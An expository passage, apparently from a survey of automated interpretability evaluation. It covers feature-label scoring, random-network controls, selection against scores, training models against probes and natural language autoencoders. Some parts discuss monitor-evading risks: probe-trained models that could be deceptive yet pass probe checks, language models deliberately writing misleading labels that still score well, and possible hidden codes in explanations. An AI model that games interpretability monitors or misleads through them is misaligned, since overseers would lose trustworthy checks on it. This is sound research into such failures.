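A cue can be present without the scorers using it. To test whether they followed the centre rule, Chen needed items on which the rule gives the wrong answer, and each of the three language models tested had only 16. Eleven were active passages with no mark in the centre, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive passages with a central mark, and all three models correctly rejected every one. So there was no sign that they followed the centre rule, though 16 items are too few to rule out a weak influence. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks. They were somewhat more accurate on features where counting works well, but those features may simply have sharper, easier patterns.

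Chen also built a test without the position cue. For 49 features, a program cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random offsets, so that the peak could fall anywhere. Nearly every feature had five active passages and five random ones. Predicting activity from the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, now gave a correlation of only 0.015.

| Simulation on the repaired passages | Real label | Shuffled label |
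|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both models clearly used the labels. The result for Llama, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is weaker than it looks, because a rule that used the true activations to choose the best position separately for each feature scored 0.171. The comparison is unfair because the models didn't have the true activations, but the rule's score shows how much accidental pattern ten passages can contain. Jev beat this rule on 38 of the 49 features, while Llama beat it on only 25.

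Jev had averaged 0.478 for the same features on the original Neuronpedia passages, so its average score depended heavily on the test set. The two sets also differ in passage length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the position cue may not explain the whole drop. The features' ranking changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets, so Chen did not show that the cue puts features in the wrong order. The test covered one scorer and one SAE.

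Repairs can fail too. When Chen joined four stored passages into a longer one, the peaks moved to the centres of the four pieces. A rule aimed at those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476. Recomputing activations without the special token that marks the beginning of a text cut their median correlation with the stored activations from 0.978 to 0.082.

### Repeating everything on an untrained network

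A label can pass both these controls and still reveal nothing the subject model has learned. To test for this, researchers keep the model's architecture but replace its weights with random numbers. They then train a new SAE on the randomized model's activations, have the usual explainer label its features, and have the usual scorer grade the labels.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

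- the normal trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each input token's embedding, so that no word looks the same twice

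They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from it. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a random active item above a random inactive one. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the version with noisy input, and this held across model sizes. Detection scores were also similar for trained and random networks.

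The random networks still received real text, which probably explains much of this. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active parts, such as the identity of the current word, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The same few parts are still there in new directions, so an SAE can find them again. In the random networks, Heap and colleagues found features active on "papers", "small" and "tasks". "The word 'papers'" may be an accurate label for the first of these. So a high score on a random network shows that a label can be accurate without describing anything learned, whereas a high score with a shuffled label would show that the test is broken.

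Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy $-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$, which is zero for a feature active on only one token. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones, where it was generally lower. In the random versions of the largest model, widely spread features tended to have low scores, but the trained version had some whose labels still fit. Comparing trained and random networks on widely spread features alone would be more informative than comparing the averages.

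Other researchers objected less to this result than to the conclusions people drew from it. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because random networks still produce single-word features, which are the easiest kind to label. The commenter pointed out that when Anthropic ran a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023, its researchers found many single-word features in the random version but could make little sense of the rest. Another reply blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that features from random networks would prove much worse. These objections are compatible with what Heap and colleagues claim, which is that average scores don't establish that an SAE has found learned computations. They don't claim that SAEs find none.

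A related control randomises the SAE instead of the subject model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed some parts of an SAE at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. One version is less random than it sounds, because it let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8. A feature could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training prefers, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the model used, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In a separate experiment on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

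A gap like 0.87 against 0.90 is meaningful only if it is larger than the score's random variation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE for the same layer of the same model five times with different random seeds. The interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single scores would have to differ by about 0.016 to be reliably different. By that standard, the gap of 0.03 is real but small. Chanin also found that retraining an SAE from a different random start adds more variation, often enough to hide differences between similar SAEs.

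### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The error came from multiple comparisons. If each of many tests has a small chance of a false positive, some will come out positive even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. In its small demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Many components of the model's activations were tested for a correlation with the reviewer's opinion, and several passed the usual 5% threshold.

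When researchers test many labels, some worthless ones will pass by chance. Suppose a researcher compares each of 10,000 labels with 99 shuffled ones and keeps those that beat all 99. A worthless label passes about once in a hundred times, so around 100 would pass even if every label were worthless. If 6,000 pass, fewer than 2% of them are likely to be worthless, but if only 120 pass, most of them may be. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction uses this reasoning to set the threshold. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.000005. Reaching that would take at least 199,999 shuffled labels per feature, which is usually too much computation.

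Neither correction would have removed Heap and colleagues' result, because the random networks scored far above chance. The important comparison was between the trained network and a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They would then report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives to the claim that the network learned the proposed computation.

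The choice of control depends on the claim. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the pattern was already present in them. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether the pattern depends on what that block learned. Using a partly trained copy of the model shows whether the pattern was there earlier in training.

The paper calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all do it. For example, the explanations "mentions of French cities" and "capitalised words that look French" could both beat a shuffled label, every rule that uses no explanation, and the random network.

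## Choosing or training an explainer on the score

The controls in the previous section show whether a score depends on the explanation, but not what happens when a program searches for explanations with high scores. The program can pick the highest-scoring of several drafts for one feature, train an explainer to write drafts that score well, or train the subject model until explanations of its internals score well. Each method can raise scores by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of producing better explanations.

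### How much of a winning score is real

Suppose an explainer drafts 16 labels for the French-city feature and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the label's true quality plus the scorer's error. Assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across drafts, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}=0.0707$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen label's expected score is 1.77 × 0.0707 = 0.125 above the mean.

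Only part of this rise is real, because a draft can win by being good or by being lucky. On average, quality accounts for the same share of the rise as it does of the variance in the scores. If $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and $m_k$ is the average height of the best of $k$ draws in standard deviations, then

$$\text{rise in score}=m_k\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \text{rise in quality}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\times\text{rise in score}$$

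Here half of the rise in score is real, so quality rises by only 0.062. If the average draft has a true quality of 0.70, the winner scores about 0.82, but its true quality is about 0.76, which is roughly what a second test with new errors would show. Selection works better when the drafts differ more in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.20, about 94% of the rise would be real.

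The formula assumes that the errors in the drafts' scores are independent. In practice, passages that are easy to guess raise all the drafts' scores together, without changing which draft wins. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all 16 drafts, the winner's score rises by 0.099 and its quality by 0.079. Selection is then more reliable, but all 16 scores may be too high by the same unknown amount. Scoring a shuffled label can reveal this shared error.

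A scorer can also misjudge the same label in the same way every time, for instance by rating labels that list many specific words too highly. If half the error variance comes from such biases and half from the choice of passages, the rise of 0.125 consists of 0.062 from quality, 0.031 from luck with the passages and 0.031 from the scorer's biases. Scoring the winner again on new passages removes only the part due to luck.

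Rare, large errors do the most damage. Suppose the scorer judges 49 labels in 50 perfectly and overrates the other by 0.36, perhaps because its wording happens to match the test passages. The standard deviation of the error is still 0.05. The chance that at least one draft is overrated is 28% among 16 drafts and 87% among 100, and an overrated draft will almost certainly win whatever its quality.

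| Invented example: average rise from keeping the best draft | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: quality | Rare, large errors: score | Rare, large errors: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drafts | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.048 |
| 16 drafts | 0.125 | 0.062 | 0.157 | 0.065 |
| 100 drafts | 0.177 | 0.089 | 0.345 | 0.040 |

Choosing from more drafts always helps if the score's errors are normally distributed, although the score rises by more than the label improves. If the errors are rare but large, choosing from 100 drafts gives a worse label on average than choosing from four, even though the score rises fivefold.

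Rewriting one label many times has a similar effect. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an explainer that repeatedly revises its descriptions in response to the neuron's activations. Each time a program keeps a revision because it scores higher, it selects on the score again. An AI agent with more freedom can also look for flaws in the metric.

### Training an explainer on the winners

Researchers can also train the explainer on the highest-scoring labels, so that it learns to write similar ones. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. GPT-4o-mini drafted 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the team fine-tuned it on each neuron's label with the highest simulation score. The trained explainer then wrote 25 drafts for each of the model's 458,752 neurons, and the team published the best one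 for each.

The drafts could differ a lot. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab", the scores of five drafts ranged from 0.01 to 0.86, and only the best draft named the fragment, so selection clearly found a better label there. Over many neurons, the average score of the best draft followed a power law in the number of drafts, rising quickly at first and then levelling off towards a limit. Training raised the limit. With 50 drafts, the trained explainer reached a score that the untrained one would have needed about 150 drafts to reach.

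A trained explainer can learn to exploit a scorer's habits because they are the same for every neuron. Those habits will then affect even a single draft. Training should teach the explainer much less about exploiting luck with the passages, since that luck varies from neuron to neuron. The Transluce scorer was itself a fine-tuned model, and its final version learned from labels that an earlier version had chosen. Choi and colleagues warned that such a scorer could pick up patterns that people can't interpret and reward labels that people understand less well.

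On 100 neurons, the team compared the best of 25 machine drafts with labels by a human expert, who could also see the scores and tried about three labels per neuron. On new test passages, the machine labels averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The team then replaced the fine-tuned scorer with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, given only instructions. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the machine labels still scored about 11% higher, so their lead was not due only to the fine-tuned scorer.

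In the other check, labels chosen on one set of passages scored only 0.04 lower on average on another set, so luck played a small part in their scores. But both sets consisted mostly of each neuron's strongest activations, and both scorers did the same task, so neither check could expose a label that was wrong about weaker activations. Puri and colleagues found low purity among this project's labels with high simulation scores.

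### Rewarding labels that activate the feature

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained an explainer on the subject model's activations. The explainer receives the feature's direction instead of example passages. A program adds this direction to the explainer's own activations, which is possible because the explainer is a version of the subject model and its activations have the same size. The explainer first learns to imitate labels from Neuronpedia.

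For each new feature, the explainer then drafts six labels. Another language model writes four short texts from each label, and a program runs them through the subject model. If $a(t)$ is the feature's activation on text $t$ and $T(e)$ is the set of four texts written from label $e$, the reward is

$$s(e)=\max_{t\in T(e)} a(t)$$

The program pairs the label that has the highest reward with a weaker one, usually the best of those whose reward is at least 15% lower. It trains the explainer on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred label $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected label $y_l$:

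$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the explainer being trained gives to a label, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this round of training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the explainer closer to its starting point. After one round, the program collects new drafts from the improved explainer and repeats the training once.

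He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 features per layer that it had not seen in training. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Metric | Original Neuronpedia labels | Best competitor | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 33.9% | 55.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 58.4% |
| Input score | 49.0% | 63.3% (GPT-5) | 68.0% |
| Output score | 69.3% | 71.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 76.0% |

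SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six combinations of model and layer. It also ranked first in five of the six on input score and five of the six on output score, narrowly missing first place in the remaining case for each. These are good results for an explainer with 8 to 27 billion parameters. How much they show about faithfulness depends on how much the metrics differ from the training reward.

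Generative accuracy is very close to the training reward. A language model writes ten sentences from the label, and the metric is the share of them on which the feature reaches half its recorded maximum. The metric does add some information, because the reward needs only one successful text in four, so a label that is too broad can earn full reward but score lower on generative accuracy. He and colleagues also used different instructions for writing the test sentences, so that the explainer could not simply adapt to one prompt. The input score, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test on five matching and five unrelated sentences, measures nearly the same thing.

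Like other scores on text written from the label, these measures don't penalise a label for being too narrow, and the reward can even favour a narrow one. "Lyon and Marseille" would score at least as high as "French cities" if those two names activated the feature most strongly. Two of the published examples suggest that training encourages narrow labels. One label names the Dart programming language, a particular library, a file, a class and two other programming terms. A sentence containing nearly all of them activated the feature at 135.5, while the highest value in Neuronpedia's records was 80.6. For another feature, a sentence listing film titles with the word "Hates" reached 12.4, against a recorded maximum of 3.0. He and colleagues present these high activations as a success, and the labels do identify something that the features respond to. But text that activates a feature four times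 as strongly as any recorded passage may not be typical of the text that usually activates it.

The output score is Gur-Arieh and colleagues' multiple-choice steering test, which is more independent of the reward. SAEExplainer beat the Neuronpedia labels by 24.5 percentage points on generative accuracy, 19.0 on input score and 6.7 on output score, so the gains were smaller on metrics more independent of the reward. This pattern is suggestive but not conclusive, because the output score started much higher and may have had less room to rise.

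Another experiment supports this. When the team increased the number of drafts per feature from two to six and then to ten, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell each time. They concluded that selecting strictly for maximum activation narrows the meaning of the labels, and they settled on six drafts.

SAEExplainer's labels also helped people tell which texts activate a feature. For each of 50 features, three annotators saw a label and two similar texts, and chose the text they thought activated the feature. They were right for an average of 43.7 features with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with the original ones, where guessing would give 25. This is good evidence that the labels are less vague, but not that they cover the whole feature, because the correct text was always one with high activation. A recall test on ordinary text, with activations of every strength,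 would check coverage. Natural language autoencoders also need a test separate from their training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction.

### Training the subject model on its own internals

Training can also change the subject model itself, in which case the reward usually comes from a probe (a classifier applied to the model's activations). A probe relies on an explanation, such as that a certain activation pattern means the model is making something up. Training on the probe's output can change the model's behaviour, or it can make the explanation false.

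Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues for this kind of training because some behaviour is hard to judge from the output. Checking factual claims, for example, takes a person or a language model with web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried it on Gemma 3 12B in *Features as Rewards*. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims in Gemma's answers, and the team trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it, and further probes graded the result. Computing these rewards cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

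The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the model in training could earn reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims, but most of that reduction came from inserting corrections into the answers. The trained model alone accounted for 10 percentage points. It made as many claims per answer as before, so it had not just become less informative. The evaluation's main weakness is that Gemini also judged the final answers, with the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training data. An error that Gemini made consistently would raise both the reward and the measured improvement.

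Such training could weaken a check that developers need later. If they plan to use probes to find out whether a finished model is deceptive, training on probes could produce a deceptive model that passes the check. In the forum thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one commenter argued that the pressure of training moves into the parts of the model that researchers don't understand. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that this need not happen if the reward doesn't directly change what the tool reads, though subtler failures remain possible. The frozen copy is one attempt to meet that condition.

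Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. He sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Internals might also show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. Nanda is more worried about training that keeps updating the probe, because the model might end up with activations that no probe can read easily.

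*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With fixed probes for harmful content, training reduced the penalty from the probes to zero, but the models kept complying with many harmful requests. With continuously updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially, but many of the new responses were garbled text, which counts as harmless but isn't good behaviour. In a separate experiment on honesty, the answers improved and stayed coherent. Newly trained probes could detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original models, which is evidence against Nanda's specific worry. The paper doesn't show that other tools, such as feature labels, remain accurate, or that new probes would work as well after stronger training.

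Prasad and colleagues also found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's, but they tested this in only one training run. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this result only a first data point.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Safeguards have to protect against deliberate deception as well as accidental errors. In *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found that language models told to mislead wrote feature labels that scored about as well as ordinary ones.

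The safeguard that takes the least compute is to score the winning labels again on fresh passages, which removes the effect of luck but not of the scorer's biases. Transluce used 2,891 GPU hours to score all the drafts for its database, and estimated that scoring only the winners on new passages would take 116 hours (about 4% as much). It checked a sample of 100 neurons instead, which is enough to estimate the average drop in score but not to correct each label's score.

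Finding those habits takes a held-out scorer that wasn't used in selection or training. It should do a different task, because a second language model that predicts activations from the same kind of passage may share the first one's mistakes. For an explainer trained to activate features, suitable tests are recall on ordinary text and the effects of steering. These tests need more computation or more carefully prepared data, which is often why researchers didn't train on them.

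Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a similar division for subject models, with low-compute interpretability tools used during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test. The essay acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts could all fail together.

A scorer remains held out only if nobody uses its results to train or choose the explainer. If a team tries five training recipes and publishes the one with the best held-out score, it has selected on that score too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which is about a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT), warns that developers can accidentally optimise held-out measures in many ways. A team can notice this more easily if it records every decision that used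 the score, and it can reserve one further test to run once at the end.

Limiting the optimisation also helps, whether by comparing fewer drafts, stopping training early or using a larger $\beta$ in DPO. This gives up some real improvement. For selection the loss is often small, because each additional draft adds less than the one before. With normally distributed errors, going from 16 drafts to 100 multiplies the computation by about six and the gain in quality by 1.4.

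To choose the limit, researchers can plot the trained score against an untouched one, with a point for each number of drafts or each saved stage of training. While both scores rise, the optimisation is probably improving the explanations. If the trained score keeps rising but the untouched score stays flat, further optimisation is probably exploiting the scorer, though the untouched score may also have reached its ceiling. If the untouched score falls, researchers should go back to an earlier stage. With the rare, large errors in the table above, a curve of true quality would peak at 0.065 for 16 drafts and drop to 0.040 for 100.

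Real curves are less clear, because nobody can plot true quality and the untouched score has its own errors. In He and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 on 300 features, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in output score ran from 0 to 12 percentage points. Detecting a decline of two or three points would take several times as many features, and the team would have to repeat that test at every point on the curve.

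## Explanations trained to reconstruct activations

An explainer trained to raise its score can learn the scorer's quirks. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the scorer also trains on the explainer's text, so each adapts to the other. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code, then rebuilds the input from that code. An NLA's code is a few short paragraphs of English, whereas an SAE's is a list of feature strengths that someone still has to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built NLAs for three Claude models. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

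The method does not need a correct description to compare the explanation with. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Reconstruction is therefore the training target. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that it is also the usual test of whether an explanation is faithful.

### How the two models train

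An NLA consists of two modified copies of the subject model. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation and a placeholder token, whose embedding is replaced with that activation. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. Its only input is the verbalizer's text. A learned linear map with a constant added converts the reconstructor's activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

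If $h$ is the original activation, $V$ the verbalizer, $z$ the text it writes and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

A program first scales every activation to length 1, so the loss ignores how large it was. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

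$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

Training can't start from plain copies of the subject model, because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the subject model's activation at each cut, and give Claude Opus 4.5 the text up to there. They ask Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so both models learn from its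 guess about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning follows, and each step has three parts:

1. The verbalizer writes a group of different explanations for each activation.
2. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, which moves its guess for each explanation closer to the true activation.
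3. A program rewards each explanation according to its reconstruction error, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write explanations like those that beat the rest of their group.

The reward for an explanation has two terms:

$$-\log\lVert h-R(z)\rVert-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V\,\|\,V_0)$$

The first term increases as the reconstruction error shrinks. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the current verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of $V_0$, the verbalizer after the warm start. A larger $\beta$ holds the verbalizer closer to its original way of writing, which keeps the text fluent.

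These precautions are necessary. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became unreadable while the FVE score rose.

### What the loss leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The loss also doesn't require the text to be true. Suppose the subject model processes a passage about a train from Lyon, and the verbalizer describes everything correctly except that it always swaps the names "Lyon" and "Marseille". A reconstructor that has learned the same swap will rebuild every activation as well as it would from correct descriptions.

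This holds for any reversible rule $\pi$ for rewriting texts. If the verbalizer writes $\pi(z)$ instead of $z$, and a new reconstructor $R'$ undoes the rule before doing what $R$ did, then

$$R'(\pi(z))=R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))=R(z)$$

and the loss is exactly the same. Even perfect reconstruction could not distinguish the true text from the swapped one.

Anything that keeps the text accurate must therefore come from elsewhere. Both models start as copies of a language model that already uses "Lyon" to mean Lyon, which probably makes the true word the easiest to decode. The warm start also helps if Claude's descriptions are accurate, and the penalty then discourages the verbalizer from moving away from that starting point. But if those descriptions had contained the Lyon–Marseille swap, the penalty would have helped preserve it too.

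*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to pick out an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. The paper imagines an explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the reason would not lower the score, and a similarly worded false reason might score just as well. Yet someone checking the model's intentions wants to know the reason. In tests reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), explanations always beat those written for other activations, but they beat copies with one false claim only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

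### Evidence that the text carries information

Anthropic's NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount.

To find out whether the text also became more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests on activations whose content they could anticipate. In one, the subject model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions where a mark is always on the right answer or always on a wrong one, and the explanation has to show which. Results improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only modestly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

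FVE and informativeness rose together within a training run, but their relationship was less consistent across models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but the best results on four of the five tests, although the subject models differ too much for a clean comparison. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests measure whether explanations generated from activations retain information from the text, not whether they reveal anything that a reader of the text would miss.

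The team also looked for a hidden code between the two models by rewriting explanations and measuring how much FVE fell. Rewrites that kept the meaning, such as shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing and translating into French, caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictions, or compressing an explanation to two or three sentences, caused much larger drops, but these rewrites also remove information, so the drops are not clear evidence of a code.

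This is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information, but that meaning can be false. If the text says "Marseille" where it should say "Lyon", a French translation will also say "Marseille", and the reconstructor can still map it back to "Lyon".

The explanations generally agreed with the SAE features active at the same point, though the explanations' claims were often too specific for a precise comparison. Writing quality declined steadily during training, while the rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than names or details, and when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

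The researchers also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. Training did not reduce false claims, even though the gap between true and false claims suggests it would. Šekrst and Geld interpret the order of these effects as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's content, not to whether it is true. If the text is about a Korean dynasty, for instance, naming the wrong king of that dynasty still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation.

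### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested explanations by intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z)$, gave a direction for steering. A program added it to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

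$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

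This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer's text was true, since a push from "rabbit" towards "mouse" might make the model mention mice even if it had never planned to write "rabbit".

Another experiment avoids naming the desired output. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt hints that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. They took this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that the steering works like an extra instruction that even numbers incur a penalty. The result would then show that the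 activation influences the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, a team at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried something similar to the hypothetical Lyon–Marseille swap. It used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For the warm start, Claude wrote ordinary descriptions in the control run, but in the other run it had to write false statements related to each text. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

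After training, the team ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and judged each claim against the text, giving partial credit for half-true ones. The team called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, because nobody could establish what was true of the activation.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
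| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but 99.3% of the claims from one were implausible, and the other made plausible claims about eleven times as often. A user who saw only the FVE would have no reason to prefer either. The ordinary run is also worrying because its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two thirds while its reconstructions improved.

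Part of the reason may be that the false descriptions were partly true. Even when Claude had to make things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about the last word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA warm-started on that passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have been informative. If they varied with the text in a regular way, the reconstructor could learn what each kind of false claim indicated about the text. The team did not measure how much each of these factors contributes. Very different kinds of writing can also earn nearly the same score. In a quick follow-up, an NLA warm-started on attempts to quote the last 64 tokens also reached 0.67, and its output read like a loose imitation of the original text.

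Two other experiments gave more encouraging results. In the first, the team added a sentence to every description in the warm start, modeled on the Roman senator Cato the Elder's call to destroy Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence every time, but it disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. In the second, the team had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing a pattern in a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, it appeared in 2 of 1,000, without affection, as in a reference to Carthage College.

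The likely reason is the 150-token limit on explanations. A sentence that is the same for every activation uses up tokens without helping reconstruction, but a false statement that changes with the activation can help, so training creates no pressure to remove it. The Carthage experiments show that an NLA can lose an irrelevant bias from its warm start, but they are weak evidence that it would lose biases that depend on the text.

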